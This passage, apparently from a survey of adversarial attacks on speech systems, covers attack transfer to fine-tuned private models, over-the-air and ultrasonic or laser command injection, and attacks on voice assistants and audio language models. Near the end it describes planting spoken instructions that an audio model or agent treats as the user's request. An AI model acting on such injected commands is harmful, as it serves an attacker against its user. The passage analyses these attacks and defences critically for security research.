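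Shuffling helped on every unseen model. It helped most on transcription, where it raised the error rate by more than ten percentage points. The paper reports average gains of 23% for transcription, 14.7% for speaker verification and 6.3% for commands when shuffling is combined with six existing attacks. These are relative improvements. One of the six attacks became less effective on all three tasks, and its transcription error rate fell almost to the rate for unaltered speech.

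It is tempting to conclude from the table that command classifiers are the most exposed to transferred attacks and transcription the least. The measures don't support such a ranking. A command clip contains one word, so one error spoils the whole clip, whereas a sentence gives the model many chances to be wrong. If each word in a 20-word sentence has a 12.4% chance of error, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

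1 − 0.876^20 ≈ 93%

Transcription would then look more vulnerable than command classification if errors were counted per clip. Real errors cluster, so the true share of clips with an error would be lower, and some sentences contain an error without any attack. Even so, the choice of measure alone can reverse which task looks more vulnerable.

Whether a system still accepts a speaker at a similarity of 0.65 depends on its threshold, so the figure is not an error rate. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would accept the speaker, and one with a threshold of 0.7 would reject them. Deng and colleagues also compared each altered clip with the recording it came from, which is why the similarity without an attack is exactly 1. Two separate recordings of the same person normally score lower than that, so part of the drop to 0.65 may be no larger than everyday variation in a voice.

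The attacks are not equally loud, even with a shared limit. If a clip's typical amplitude is 10% of full scale, a perturbation that stays at the limit throughout gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 10 dB. The same perturbation is more noticeable in a quieter clip. The table does show how much less effective each attack is on an unseen model than on its surrogate, and the drop is very large for transcription.

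### Models with a common ancestor

In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues noticed a possible exception. The attack *CommanderSong* (2018) transferred from Kaldi to a service run by the Chinese company iFlytek, but not to DeepSpeech. They guessed that iFlytek had fine-tuned the same Kaldi model, that is, trained it further on new data.

Olivier and Raj tested the idea of shared ancestry by transferring attacks between models whose relationships were known. Some were versions of Wav2Vec 2.0, which first learns from speech without transcripts (self-supervised pretraining) and then learns to transcribe from labelled recordings. The untargeted attacks in this table had a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 dB. The last column measures errors relative to the attacker's target sentence, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

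| Surrogate | Target | What they share | Word error rate, untargeted | Error against the chosen sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, CTC | LSTM, encoder-decoder | Training data only | 14% | 96% |
| LSTM, CTC | Transformer, encoder-decoder | Training data only | 34% | 108% |
| LSTM, CTC | LSTM, encoder-decoder | The encoder | 121% | 86% |
| Wav2Vec, 960 hours of transcripts | Wav2Vec, 100 hours | The pretrained model | 80% | 48% |
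| Wav2Vec, 100 hours | Wav2Vec, 960 hours | The pretrained model | 84% | 61% |
| Wav2Vec large | Wav2Vec, 960 hours | The pretraining method | 37% | 63% |

Untargeted attacks transferred strongly whenever the two models shared trained weights. Attacks aimed at a chosen sentence transferred only in part, and only between Wav2Vec models. The last row is the most surprising, because the target model reproduced part of the attacker's sentence even though the two models differed in size and starting weights.

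Another test used only the pretrained model, before it had learned to transcribe. Olivier and Raj looked for a perturbation that moved its internal representation c as far as possible, by maximising

‖c(x + δ) − c(x)‖²

The attack requires no transcript. At 30 dB, it raised the word error rates of the two models fine-tuned from the pretrained model to 29% and 49%. Wav2Vec large, which is not derived from that model, had an error rate of 3.4%, close to its normal 2.9%.

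In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) extended the targeted result to other self-supervised models, including HuBERT, Data2Vec and WavLM. They removed parts of the training one at a time and identified self-supervised learning as the main cause of the transfer. The paper revises a conclusion that Abdullah had helped to establish as lead author of the 2020 survey.

### From a public model to a private one

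Many organisations now build transcription systems by fine-tuning a public model, especially for languages with little recorded speech. They keep the fine-tuned model private and may assume this protects it. *TransferBreaker*, from October 2026, tested that assumption with an attacker who has the public model but never queries the private one.

The researchers fine-tuned four public models (two versions of Whisper, a multilingual Wav2Vec 2.0 and Meta's MMS) on about 30 hours each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They then computed untargeted perturbations on the original public models, at a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 27 dB.

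The perturbations raised the fine-tuned models' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6% across the twelve combinations of model and language, with individual results ranging from 68% to 110%. The same perturbations produced an average of 136% on the original public models, so fine-tuning reduced their effect, but the transcripts were still nearly useless.

In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned two of the models on up to 1,000 hours of speech from the Polish parliament. As the training data grew from 30 to 1,000 hours, accuracy on normal speech kept improving, but the error rate under attack fell by only 4 to 5 percentage points and stayed around 82%.

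Software predicted that the altered recordings would score 0.97 out of 1 for intelligibility and 3.0 for sound quality, on a scale that ends at 4.5. The researchers describe a steady hiss that may be faintly audible in pauses, but they didn't run a listening test.

These results don't overturn the 2020 experiment, because its nine models had each learned from scratch. The linear example shows why that matters. There, an attacker who knew the sign of every weight could move the score by 0.16. Now suppose the attacker has only a surrogate's signs, and a share q of them match the target's. The matching samples push the score the right way and the others push it back, so the total is

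0.16 · (2q − 1)

If half the signs match, the expected effect is zero, as with random noise. If 60% match, the score moves by 0.032, about 25 times the typical effect of random noise. If 90% match, the attack keeps 80% of its strength. A fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy of the public one, so all the signs match at first, and training then adjusts the weights in small steps. Two networks that start from different random weights don't have this initial agreement. Real networks aren't linear, but the example explains how a perturbation can survive a lot of fine-tuning.

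The older conclusion therefore still applies to a standard targeted attack on an independently trained system. It is little reassurance to an operator whose system is derived from Whisper or another public model, at least when the attacker only wants to ruin the transcript and knows or can guess which public model was used.

### Training against the public model

The usual defence, adversarial training, adds perturbed recordings with correct transcripts to the training data. In the standard version, the developer computes the perturbations on the model in training. This lowered the average error rate under attack from 92.6% to 42.8%. The TransferBreaker method lowered it to 27.8% with three changes:

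1. The developer computes about half of the training perturbations on the public model, which is what an outside attacker would use.
2. The other half use gradients from both models. The early steps rely mostly on the public model, and by the last step both count equally.
3. A penalty keeps the fine-tuned model's internal representation of perturbed speech, h_t(x + δ), close to the public model's representation of the clean recording, h_b(x).

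Training then minimises

L(clean speech) + 4 · L(perturbed speech) + 2.5 · average of (h_t(x + δ) − h_b(x))²

The defence makes normal transcription somewhat worse. The average word error rate on unaltered speech was 18.9%, compared with 16.4% for ordinary fine-tuning and 20.3% for standard adversarial training. It may, however, improve transcription of poor recordings. After compression with a mobile-phone codec, the defended version of Whisper medium had an error rate of 15.6% on Polish, compared with 17.8% for the ordinary version. Each training pass through 30 hours of speech takes 5.2 hours instead of 25 minutes.

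Cleaning the audio before transcription was less effective. When an ordinary speech denoiser was applied before fine-tuned Whisper medium, the error rate under attack was still 64% in Polish and 63% in Portuguese. A stronger method that rebuilds the audio lowered these rates to 52% and 54%, but roughly doubled the errors on normal speech.

The 27.8% figure makes the defence look stronger than it is, because training and testing both used perturbations from the same public model. An adaptive attacker would apply the published defence to the public model, using other recordings, and then compute perturbations on that defended copy. The table shows how the defended models performed as the attacker's knowledge increased, averaged over Whisper medium and Wav2Vec 2.0 in Polish and Portuguese.

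| What the attacker has | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| No attack | 17% |
| The public model | 26% |
| The public model and the defence method | 45% |
| The same, plus the private training data | 49% |
| The private model itself | 58% |

Even without querying the private system, an attacker who knows the method causes far more errors than one who uses only the public model. Against such an attacker, the method's advantage over standard adversarial training nearly disappears. In the broader test with three models, the average error rate was 43.1% with the method and 45.0% with standard adversarial training. The researchers trained each model only once because of the cost, so a gap that small could be due to chance.

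All of these attacks were supplied to the models as files and were meant only to make the transcript wrong. The researchers didn't test the defence against targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the transcript. A defence that prevented every wrong transcript would also stop targeted attacks, but this one's error rates are too high to guarantee that.

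## Sound played through loudspeakers, rooms and telephone lines

Most of the results so far assume that the model receives every sample of x + δ exactly as the attacker computed it. Loudspeakers, rooms, microphones and telephone lines all change the sound. People still understand the speech easily, and developers can train speech models on recordings that include these changes. But a perturbation often depends on finer detail, so the same changes can stop it from working.

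### The received signal

A loudspeaker plays some frequencies more strongly than others and can't follow very sudden jumps in the signal. Part of the sound then travels straight to the microphone, while the rest arrives later after bouncing off walls and furniture. The microphone also picks up some frequencies better than others. One list of numbers can describe all of this: the impulse response h, which is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single very short click. Every sample of the attacker's sound produces its own scaled copy of h, and the microphone receives the sum of these copies plus background noise w:

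r_n = Σ h_k · (x_(n−k) + δ_(n−k)) + w_n, summed over k = 0, …, M − 1

This operation is a convolution, written h ∗ (x + δ) + w for short. M is the length of the impulse response in samples.

Suppose a room has only one echo, which is half as strong as the direct sound and travels 34 centimetres further. It arrives about a millisecond late, or 16 samples at the usual sampling rate. A 1,000 Hz tone completes one cycle in that time, so the echo raises its amplitude to 1.5 times the original. A 500 Hz tone completes half a cycle, so the echo lowers its amplitude to 0.5 times the original. A real room has thousands of echoes, and moving the microphone changes the lengths of their paths and therefore which frequencies get louder or quieter.

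If the attacker plays a perturbation while someone else is talking, the two sounds take different paths and the attacker doesn't control when the speech starts:

r_n = (h ∗ x)_n + (h′ ∗ δ)_(n−τ) + w_n

Here h′ is the impulse response from the attacker's loudspeaker and τ is the unknown delay. At 4,000 Hz, a delay of an eighth of a millisecond turns a peak of the perturbation into a trough. Sound travels about 4 centimetres in that time, so moving the loudspeaker a few centimetres can change whether the perturbation adds to or subtracts from the speech at that frequency.

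A telephone call adds effects that a convolution can't describe. Traditional lines carry only about 300 to 3,400 Hz and remove any part of a perturbation outside that band. A codec, the software that compresses the call, keeps what a listener needs to follow the speech and discards much of the rest. It is most likely to remove the sounds people are least likely to notice, which makes it harder for an attacker to create a perturbation that is both inconspicuous and able to survive the call. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations, for instance, survived MP3 compression only at a much higher volume.

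Internet calls also lose packets, which typically hold 20 milliseconds of sound each. If one packet in 100 goes missing at random, a three-second command of 150 packets arrives complete with probability

0.99^150 ≈ 22%

A missing packet won't always ruin an attack, but it is a bigger problem for an attacker who needs an exact sentence than for one who will accept any error.

### Early attacks through the air

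Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, made commands that sounded like noise. They had no access to Google's speech recogniser, so they converted spoken commands to MFCCs and back to audio, adjusting the settings until phones still recognised the result but people struggled to. They played the commands about three metres from an Android phone and an iPhone, with background noise 15 dB below the commands. The phones recognised 60% of the distorted commands and 85% of ordinary ones. Beyond 3.5 metres, the phones did not detect speech.

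The distortion hid some commands better than others. The phones recognised 95% of the distorted versions of "OK Google", while listeners understood 22%. For "call 911", the phones recognised 40% and listeners understood 94%.

Carlini and colleagues also attacked CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, with full knowledge of its parameters. Their first commands worked as audio files but failed through a loudspeaker, partly because they contained spikes that no loudspeaker could reproduce. Penalising such spikes wasn't enough, so they then played each piece of sound through the real loudspeaker during the optimisation, measured how the recorded features differed from the intended ones, and corrected for the difference. After 32 hours they had one command, which Sphinx recognised in 82 of 100 playings at half a metre in a quiet room. Listeners understood only one of 377 attempts at such commands,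 and most didn't think the sound was speech. The attacker can reuse the recording, but it is calibrated to one loudspeaker.

In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid commands in songs and used a simpler method to prepare them for playback. They added random noise during optimisation so that Kaldi had to recognise the command despite small, unpredictable changes. They then played the songs through three loudspeakers, 1.5 metres from an iPhone in a meeting room, and passed the phone's recordings to Kaldi.

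The reported success rates were 60 to 96%, depending on the loudspeaker and command. These are shares of words recognised correctly, so the share of complete commands may be lower. The perturbation was much louder in the versions made for playback. The songs used as files had signal-to-noise ratios of 14 to 18.6 dB, while the playback versions had ratios below 2 dB, which means the perturbation had more than 60% as much energy as the song.

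About 65% of listeners heard something abnormal in the playback versions, compared with 15 to 28% for the file versions, depending on the type of music. Nobody identified a word of the hidden commands, and many blamed the loudspeaker or radio for the noise, so the attack depends on people accepting a poor-quality song.

Yuan and colleagues also broadcast a song containing the command "open the door" over FM radio, and the iFlytek input app on three phones recognised the command every time. The same command worked when played from a YouTube video at a distance of up to half a metre.

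### Optimising over many rooms

An attacker who doesn't know the room can simulate many different ones and look for a perturbation that works in all of them:

minimise the average over h and w of L(f(h ∗ (x + δ) + w), t) + c · ‖δ‖

At each step, the attacker picks one or more impulse responses, computes the loss on the simulated recordings, and backpropagates the gradient through the convolution to the original samples. The method comes from image research, where researchers used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle from almost every angle.

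The linear example shows why such a perturbation usually has to be louder than one for a file. Echoes change which samples the attacker should raise or lower, and the best choices differ between rooms. If a perturbation designed for several rooms moves only three quarters of the samples in the right direction for one of them, it has half the effect there of a perturbation designed for that room alone. The attacker has to double the amplitude to compensate, which adds 6 dB.

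Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, used 615 impulse responses, most of them from databases for research on removing echoes. They also confined the perturbation to 1,000 to 4,000 Hz, a range that playback distorted less, and added random noise. They hid three short target phrases in four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song.

The attacks reached 100% success on DeepSpeech for every combination of clip and phrase, both from a loudspeaker half a metre away and over FM radio, at signal-to-noise ratios from 0.2 to 13.4 dB. The researchers picked these recordings from 500 versions of each attack, after playing every version ten times. A version with a true success rate of 80% has about a 1% chance of succeeding in all 20 playings over the loudspeaker and radio. With so many versions to choose from, some of the perfect scores may be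 partly luck. An attacker can also choose the best of many versions, but would have to test them somewhere other than the victim's room.

Between 32% and 56% of listeners noticed something abnormal, depending on the clip. None heard the hidden phrase, even after learning that the recording contained a voice.

Simulating rooms can make an over-the-air attack quieter. Yakura and Sakuma could also fool DeepSpeech with only the frequency limit and random noise, but the signal-to-noise ratio for "hello world" in the Bach clip was then −4.2 dB, compared with 9.3 dB when they included the impulse responses. The simulated version needed about a twentieth of the energy. A perturbation made with simulated rooms must still be louder than one made to attack a file, but it can be much quieter than one made to resist noise of every kind.

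*Imperio* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2019) tested whether one recording would work in different real rooms. The researchers attacked Kaldi, drawing a new simulated room with walls 2 to 15 metres long every ten optimisation steps. They played 20 recordings in a laboratory with adjustable acoustics, about three metres from the microphone. In the table, echo time is how long sound takes to fade by 60 dB, and simulated echo lengths assume 16,000 samples a second. Errors are measured against the attacker's sentence, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

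| Echo time of the real room | Word error rate, 32 ms of echo simulated | Exact sentences | Word error rate, 512 ms simulated | Exact sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 s | 42% | 5 of 20 | 33% | 2 of 20 |
| 0.51 s | 69% | 1 of 20 | 42% | 2 of 20 |
| 0.65 s | 92% | 0 of 20 | 69% | 2 of 20 |

Simulating longer echoes lowered the attack's error rate much more at the two longer echo times than at the shortest, but the average signal-to-noise ratio fell from 7.6 to 3.2 dB. Masking thresholds made the perturbations less audible but weakened the attack, raising its error rate from 33% to 70% with the longer simulation and the shortest echo time.

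Recordings computed for rooms similar to the laboratory had an error rate of 65% on speech, compared with 42% for recordings computed for rooms of all sizes. Simulating a variety of rooms therefore seems more useful to an attacker than simulating the target room accurately. One recording produced exactly the intended sentence in an office when the loudspeaker was outside an open door.

Most of the recordings still failed. Schönherr and colleagues argue that an attacker needs only one that works, which is true if the attacker can play several without raising suspicion. Qin and colleagues used the same kind of room simulator for their attack on Lingvo, but tested it only in simulation.

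### Perturbations that need no synchronisation

Room simulation doesn't solve the timing problem for live speech. For that, the attacker can also choose a random delay at each step, so that the perturbation has to work wherever it falls:

minimise the average over x, h and τ of L(f(x + h ∗ shift_τ(δ)), t)

Averaging over different recordings x also makes the perturbation universal. AdvPulse, the attack on command recordings, uses random delays to compute its short sounds. A short sound can fall entirely within a spoken command at many delays where a longer one would only partly overlap it, but it gives the attacker less time to change the answer. Putting the same energy into half the time doubles the perturbation's power, making it 3 dB louder while it plays. *Safety in Embodied AI* also lists SpecPatch (2022) among the physical attacks on speech recognisers.

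Another option is to repeat the sound, as Li and colleagues did when they looped the tune that kept Alexa asleep.

A model cuts its input into frames, and even an attacker who supplies both the speech and the perturbation can't know where the first frame will begin in a live recording. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) therefore makes eight copies of the sound at each step, gives each a different room response, and adds a random offset to its start.

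### Tests on newer models

Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, simulated more than 700 rooms at every step, each with a sofa and a curtain. The attack also simulated the loudspeaker and microphone, added random time shifts, and penalised sound above the masking thresholds. Protopopov played each recording ten times from a portable loudspeaker to a laptop and left out parts of the simulation in turn:

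| Simulation | Exact sentence | Word error rate against the target |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40% | 9% |
| No loudspeaker or microphone | 20% | 20% |
| No time shifts | 10% | 24% |
| No rooms | 0% | 87% |

Each recording was played ten times, so 40% and 20% mean four successes and two, and the difference could be chance. The result without rooms is much clearer because nearly all of the attacker's sentence disappeared.

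The masking penalty raised the attack's success rate from 0 to 40%, although Protopopov had expected it to weaken the attack. The extra computation may explain the increase. The program ran for 11.5 hours with the penalty but only an hour without it, because it stopped as soon as the attack worked in every simulated room. An equally long run without the penalty would show whether masking itself helped. The sound was still audible as noise, and Protopopov gave up on making it inaudible because the number of steps grew too quickly with stronger masking.

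Disrupting a transcript through the air is easier than forcing a chosen sentence. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* also tested its rebuilt speech through a loudspeaker and smartphones. Whisper small had a word error rate of 78% on this speech, compared with 7% on clean speech played the same way. The error rate was 75% when the rebuilt speech was supplied as files, so playback didn't noticeably weaken the attack. The test covered one indoor setting and did not try to produce a chosen sentence.

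Attackers can also target language models that accept sound directly. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, computed noise that made Qwen2-Audio respond as if someone had said "Hey Qwen" or asked it to change a calendar event. Playing adversarial background noise while people used such models also made the answers worse.

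Some attacks on these models use ordinary speech instead of a computed perturbation. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) mixes spoken instructions with a user's own speech, and in one version the instructions are in a foreign language. The researchers tested this at 2 to 5 metres. For some combinations of attack and model, the attack still succeeded about half the time when the sound arrived at 90 degrees to the microphone. A voice may carry across a room better than a fine perturbation, but people nearby can hear it.

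*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* found that most studies in its field still test attacks only as audio files. It adds that perturbations designed to account for room responses often lose much of their effect under realistic conditions.

### Commands that only the microphone receives

Attackers can avoid fooling the speech model altogether by giving it a normal command in a form that people can't hear. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, did this with ultrasound. If m(t) is the spoken command and f_c is a frequency above human hearing, the loudspeaker plays

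s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πf_c t)

A perfect microphone would pass this on unchanged, and a filter would then remove it. Real microphones are slightly nonlinear, so their output is closer to A · s + B · s². Squaring the signal produces some components at very high frequencies, which the filter removes, and a part at ordinary frequencies:

(B / 2) · (1 + 2m(t) + m(t)²)

The middle term is the original command. The constant carries no sound, and the last term adds some distortion. The speech model therefore receives a fairly normal recording of a spoken command.

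Zhang and colleagues tested 16 kinds of device with seven speech recognition systems, and the attack worked on nearly all of them. Its maximum range was between 2 and 175 centimetres, depending on the device. The range varied widely even among Apple devices running Siri, so the microphone hardware mattered more than the speech model. Background noise also reduced success. An Apple Watch recognised "turn on airplane mode" every time with office noise, but only 30% of the time with street noise.

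*Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reported that an Android phone responded to every command at three metres and an Amazon Echo responded to 80% at two metres. More power extends the range only until the loudspeaker's own nonlinearity makes the command audible. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) describes an attack that reached 7.6 metres with an array of loudspeakers.

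In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) used a laser instead of sound. They varied its brightness in step with a recorded command and aimed it at the opening of a microphone, which converted the changing light into an electrical signal. After they covered the microphone's chip with opaque material, light aimed at the chip had no effect, but light aimed at the diaphragm still produced a signal. They concluded that the light acts on the chip electrically and probably also makes the diaphragm vibrate.

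All 17 voice-controlled devices tested responded at close range to commands sent by laser. Some smart speakers also responded from 110 metres away, the full length of the test corridor, to a beam no more powerful than that of a legal laser pointer. Phones needed a stronger beam and responded only up to 10 metres away. The attack also works through a closed window, but it needs a clear line of sight and careful aim, and an owner may notice the light or the device's reply.

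The recordings in these experiments contain real commands, so even a model that transcribed them perfectly would carry them out. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a speech model can resist perturbations.

### The channel each task faces

An attack that works only on audio files may be useless against some tasks but practical against others. The table shows how audio usually reaches the system in each task.

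| Task | Usual channel | Main obstacle for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Wake-word detection | Open air | Echoes, distance and the timing of live speech |
| Command classification | Open air | The same, unless the attacker supplies the whole command |
| Speaker recognition for a login | Telephone | Narrow bandwidth, compression and lost packets |
| Transcription | Uploaded files and live streams | Compression for files, timing for live speech |

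Tests of wake words and commands should play the audio through a loudspeaker in a room. The Alexa music study did this, but most of the command classification results come from audio files given directly to the model.

An attacker targeting voice login by telephone can feed an audio file straight into the call, so the sound never passes through a room. Playback tests don't measure how the line changes that file. The large dataset from Wang and colleagues covers loudspeakers and phones in a soundproof studio, which is closer to a smart speaker checking its owner's voice than to a bank checking a caller's. The Kenansville attack worked over a telephone line, but only at making transcripts wrong, which is easier than impersonating a particular customer.

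Results from tests that feed audio files directly to the system are most realistic for transcription. Someone who uploads a video controls the audio that reaches the transcriber, except for changes the platform makes when it compresses the file. A participant in an online meeting can also feed altered sound directly into the call. Someone trying to disrupt a transcriber in the same room has to deal with echoes and timing, as does anyone attacking a smart speaker.

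## Voice assistants that combine wake word, identity and transcript

Most experiments test one speech model at a time, but a voice assistant runs several in sequence. A request such as "Alexa, order more coffee" goes through roughly these steps:

1. A small detector on the device picks out the wake word, and on many assistants a larger model in the cloud checks it.
2. A transcription model turns the request into text.
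3. Another program works out what action the text calls for and fills in the details, such as the product.
4. A speaker model may check who is talking, for example before a purchase.
5. The assistant acts, sometimes after asking for confirmation.

The order varies. Apple's speaker check, for instance, comes straight after the trigger phrase.

To order coffee on another person's account, an attacker has to get through wake word detection, speaker identification and transcription, but breaking any one of these steps is enough to make a request fail.

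### Multiplying the success rates

Suppose an attacker plays a disguised command through a loudspeaker. In separate tests, such sounds woke the device 80% of the time, produced the chosen transcript 60% of the time and passed the speaker check 50% of the time. Multiplying these assumed rates gives

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 24%

This is correct only if the steps succeed or fail independently, which is unlikely when all the models receive the same sound in the same room. Suppose half the attempts are made close to the device in a quiet room, where the three rates are 100%, 100% and 90%. The other half are made across a noisy room, where the rates are 60%, 20% and 10%. The averages are still 80%, 60% and 50%, but the attack succeeds in 90% of the quiet attempts and about 1% of the noisy ones, or 46% overall.

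Multiplying the three success rates can also overstate the danger. The rates may have been measured on three different sounds, and a perturbation loud enough to plant a command may make the voice match fail. If the speaker model rejects most of the sounds that fool the transcription model, the joint rate could be close to zero. The three averages alone are consistent with any joint rate from 0 to 50%.

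A tester can avoid the problem by counting how often a single sound gets through every step. The tester can also measure each step's pass rate only on the sounds that passed the previous steps, then multiply these conditional rates to get the joint rate.

An attacker doesn't always need a single sound that gets past wake word detection, speaker identification and transcription. If a device checks the voice only during the wake phrase, the attacker could play that phrase in a clone of the owner's voice, then give the command in a different voice.

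### One perturbation for two tasks

In January 2026, Sun and colleagues tried to attack transcription and speaker recognition with a single universal perturbation. They argue that an attack on only one is not a real threat to an assistant that checks both. They say most earlier attacks targeted only one task, although *Safety in Embodied AI* lists AdvPulse (2020) as an attack on both speech recognisers and speaker verifiers.

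They first checked whether the two aims conflict. For a given perturbation, they computed the cosine similarity between the gradients of the transcription loss and the speaker loss. A value near −1 would mean that every small step towards one aim undoes progress towards the other. The values clustered tightly around zero, so a small step towards one aim barely affects the other.

Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the two kinds of model rely on largely separate features of speech. The evidence is weak, because two random directions in a space of 16,000 samples typically have a cosine of only about 0.008. The result does show that the aims don't conflict, at least for small steps. However, both perturbations count toward any limit on loudness, and adding two equally strong perturbations at right angles doubles the energy, an increase of 3 dB.

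The attack looks for one δ that maximises

the average over x of P(t | x + δ) · P(s | x + δ)

where t is a target phrase and s is a target speaker. Multiplying is reasonable here because it happens for each recording separately, before the averaging. In practice, Sun and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of a transcription loss, a speaker loss and a masking penalty.

The speaker loss combines three surrogate models whose losses differ in scale, so a plain sum would let one model dominate. For each model k, the method keeps a running average μ_k and a running spread s_k of the loss L_k, and uses

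max(0, (L_k − μ_k) / s_k)

A model with a loss of 10, an average of 8 and a spread of 2 contributes 1, and so does a model with a loss of 0.6, an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.1. A model whose loss is below its recent average contributes nothing to that step.

Sun and colleagues computed the perturbation on 500 audiobook clips, with Whisper small as the surrogate for transcription. They compared it with four earlier universal attacks. The 2020 attack tested on 109 speakers and a 2024 attack by Hanina and colleagues target speaker models, while AdvDDoS (2023) and an attack by Zong and colleagues (2021) target transcription. The table gives the range of results across five transcription systems and six speaker models.

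| Attack | Designed for | Signal-to-noise ratio | Transcripts broken | Clips identified as the target speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanina and colleagues | Speakers | 21.7 dB | 0–1% | 4–99% |
| The 2020 attack | Speakers | 11.9 dB | 0–7% | 0–73% |
| Sun and colleagues | Both | −7.0 dB | 60–100% | 99.9–100% |
| AdvDDoS | Transcription | −10.2 dB | 18–100% | 0–59% |
| Zong and colleagues | Transcription | −21.8 dB | 100% | 0% |

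The new perturbation broke every transcript from Whisper small and DeepSpeech 2, 84% of those from Tencent's and Alibaba's commercial services, and 60% of those from iFlytek's. It was also nearly perfect against speaker recognition, even on the three models not used to compute the perturbation (x-vector, i-vector and HuBERT). No other attack in the comparison did well against both transcription and speaker recognition.

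### What the dual-task result shows

At −7 dB the noise is louder than the speech, so anyone in the room would hear it. The masking penalty did almost nothing to hide it. Removing the penalty worsened the signal-to-noise ratio by only 0.07 dB and lowered the predicted listener rating from 1.632 to 1.625.

Random noise that loud would also break many transcripts. In Olivier and Raj's test, Whisper small got about half the words wrong with white noise at 0 dB, which is 7 dB quieter relative to the speech than Sun and colleagues' noise. Sun and colleagues report no test with random noise at their level, so it isn't clear how much of the transcription result depends on how the noise was computed rather than how loud it was.

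Chance is a less likely explanation for the speaker result, since picking one of the 81 enrolled people at random would match the target about 1% of the time. But the test was closed-set, so the models had to assign every clip to an enrolled speaker, and all the clips were aimed at one target voice. When the perturbation is much stronger than the speech, the model may assign every clip to the same person. The AdvDDoS results hint at this, because AdvDDoS had no speaker target, yet the i-vector model assigned 59% of its clips to the target speaker. An open-set system or a verification threshold might have rejected many of these recordings.

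The biggest gap is between the attack's purpose and its measure of success. An assistant carries out a command only if it recognizes the words, but Sun and colleagues count a transcript as a success when at least half its characters are wrong. They computed the perturbation to produce a chosen phrase because this made it transfer better, but they don't report how often the phrase appeared in the transcript. At most, the experiment shows an assistant receiving a garbled request and attributing it to the wrong person, not running a chosen command in another person's name. An attacker who only wants requests to fail could corrupt the transcript without attacking the speaker check.

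The paper claims "high simultaneous attack success rates", but it never measured both kinds of success on the same recording. It used 150 audiobook clips for transcription and 800 clips from another collection for speaker identification. The separation matters less than it might because the speaker success rate was almost 100%, so the joint rate should be close to the transcription rate. If the results carried over to the same clips, the joint rate would be about 84% for Tencent and 60% for iFlytek.

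### Speaker models give way to quieter sounds

The comparison table may be more informative than the new attack. The two universal attacks on speaker models had signal-to-noise ratios of about 12 and 22 dB, while the two on transcription had about −10 and −22 dB. Relative to the speech, even the quieter transcription attack had about 160 times the energy of the louder speaker attack, a difference of 22 dB.

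Sun and colleagues found a similar difference within their method. When they removed the transcription loss, the ratio improved from −7.0 to 3.3 dB, and the speaker models still classified 82% of clips as the target. Most of the loudness therefore came from the attack on transcription.

Each attack had its own limits and aims, so the gap doesn't measure the least noise each task requires. The quiet speaker attacks worked well only on ECAPA-TDNN and never succeeded more than 33% of the time on the other five models. The transcription attacks had to work on commercial services that nobody outside the companies can inspect. Neekhara and colleagues' universal perturbation for DeepSpeech was much quieter than the speech, but they had the model's gradients. Some of the extra noise was probably needed to make the attacks transfer to unknown systems.

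### What a transcript attack does to the voice

An attacker who changes a transcript may also unintentionally change the speaker's embedding. Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured this side effect in *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*. They took one recording from each of 109 speakers and used Carlini and Wagner's approach to make DeepSpeech produce 16 target phrases. They compared each altered recording with the originals, using two speaker models and a threshold that accepts 0.1% of pairs from different people.

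| Target phrase | Still matched the speaker, ECAPA-TDNN | Still matched the speaker, ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 100% | 100% |
| open the door | 100% | 100% |
| call emergency services | 97% | 98% |
| the quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog | 91% | 98% |
| A 19-word sentence about a wizard and a frog | 44% | 72% |

They also report how far apart the scores for matching and non-matching speakers are:

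d′ = (μ_same − μ_different) / √((σ²_same + σ²_different) / 2)

The μ terms are the average scores, and the σ terms are their spreads. On ECAPA-TDNN, d′ fell from 9.7 for "yes" to 3.1 for the wizard sentence. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that accepts 0.1% of strangers is also about 3.1 spreads above the strangers' average. The average genuine score would then be near the threshold, and about half the genuine speakers would fail, close to the 56% that did.

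Dar and colleagues attribute part of the shift to the sounds in the target phrase, and describe hissing consonants as especially unstable. But their results suggest that the perturbation's loudness and the phrase's length matter more. "Shhh she sees the sea fish" is full of hissing consonants, yet at least 99% of those recordings still matched. The longest phrases needed much louder perturbations, with signal-to-noise ratios around 15 dB, compared with about 40 dB for the quietest perturbations. Testing random noise at the same levels would show how much of the shift comes from the noise alone.

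This shift is consistent with Sun and colleagues' gradients, which measure only the effect of small changes. A large perturbation can move an embedding far even if the first small changes barely move it.

Short phrases are the most worrying for an assistant. An attacker who alters the owner's own recording so that it transcribes as "open the door" also gets the right identity without extra work. However, the tests compared each altered clip with the exact recording it came from, and matching separate enrolment recordings would be harder. The shift in the embedding also doesn't help a stranger, because it moves away from the original speaker but not towards a particular victim. All of these attacks were white-box and used audio files.

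### When the transcript goes to an agent

A wrong transcript can do only limited damage if the assistant can just set timers and play music. It can do much more if it goes to an AI agent, a language model that can use tools to send messages, download files or make payments. The agent receives the text without any information about how it was produced, and may treat it as the user's request.

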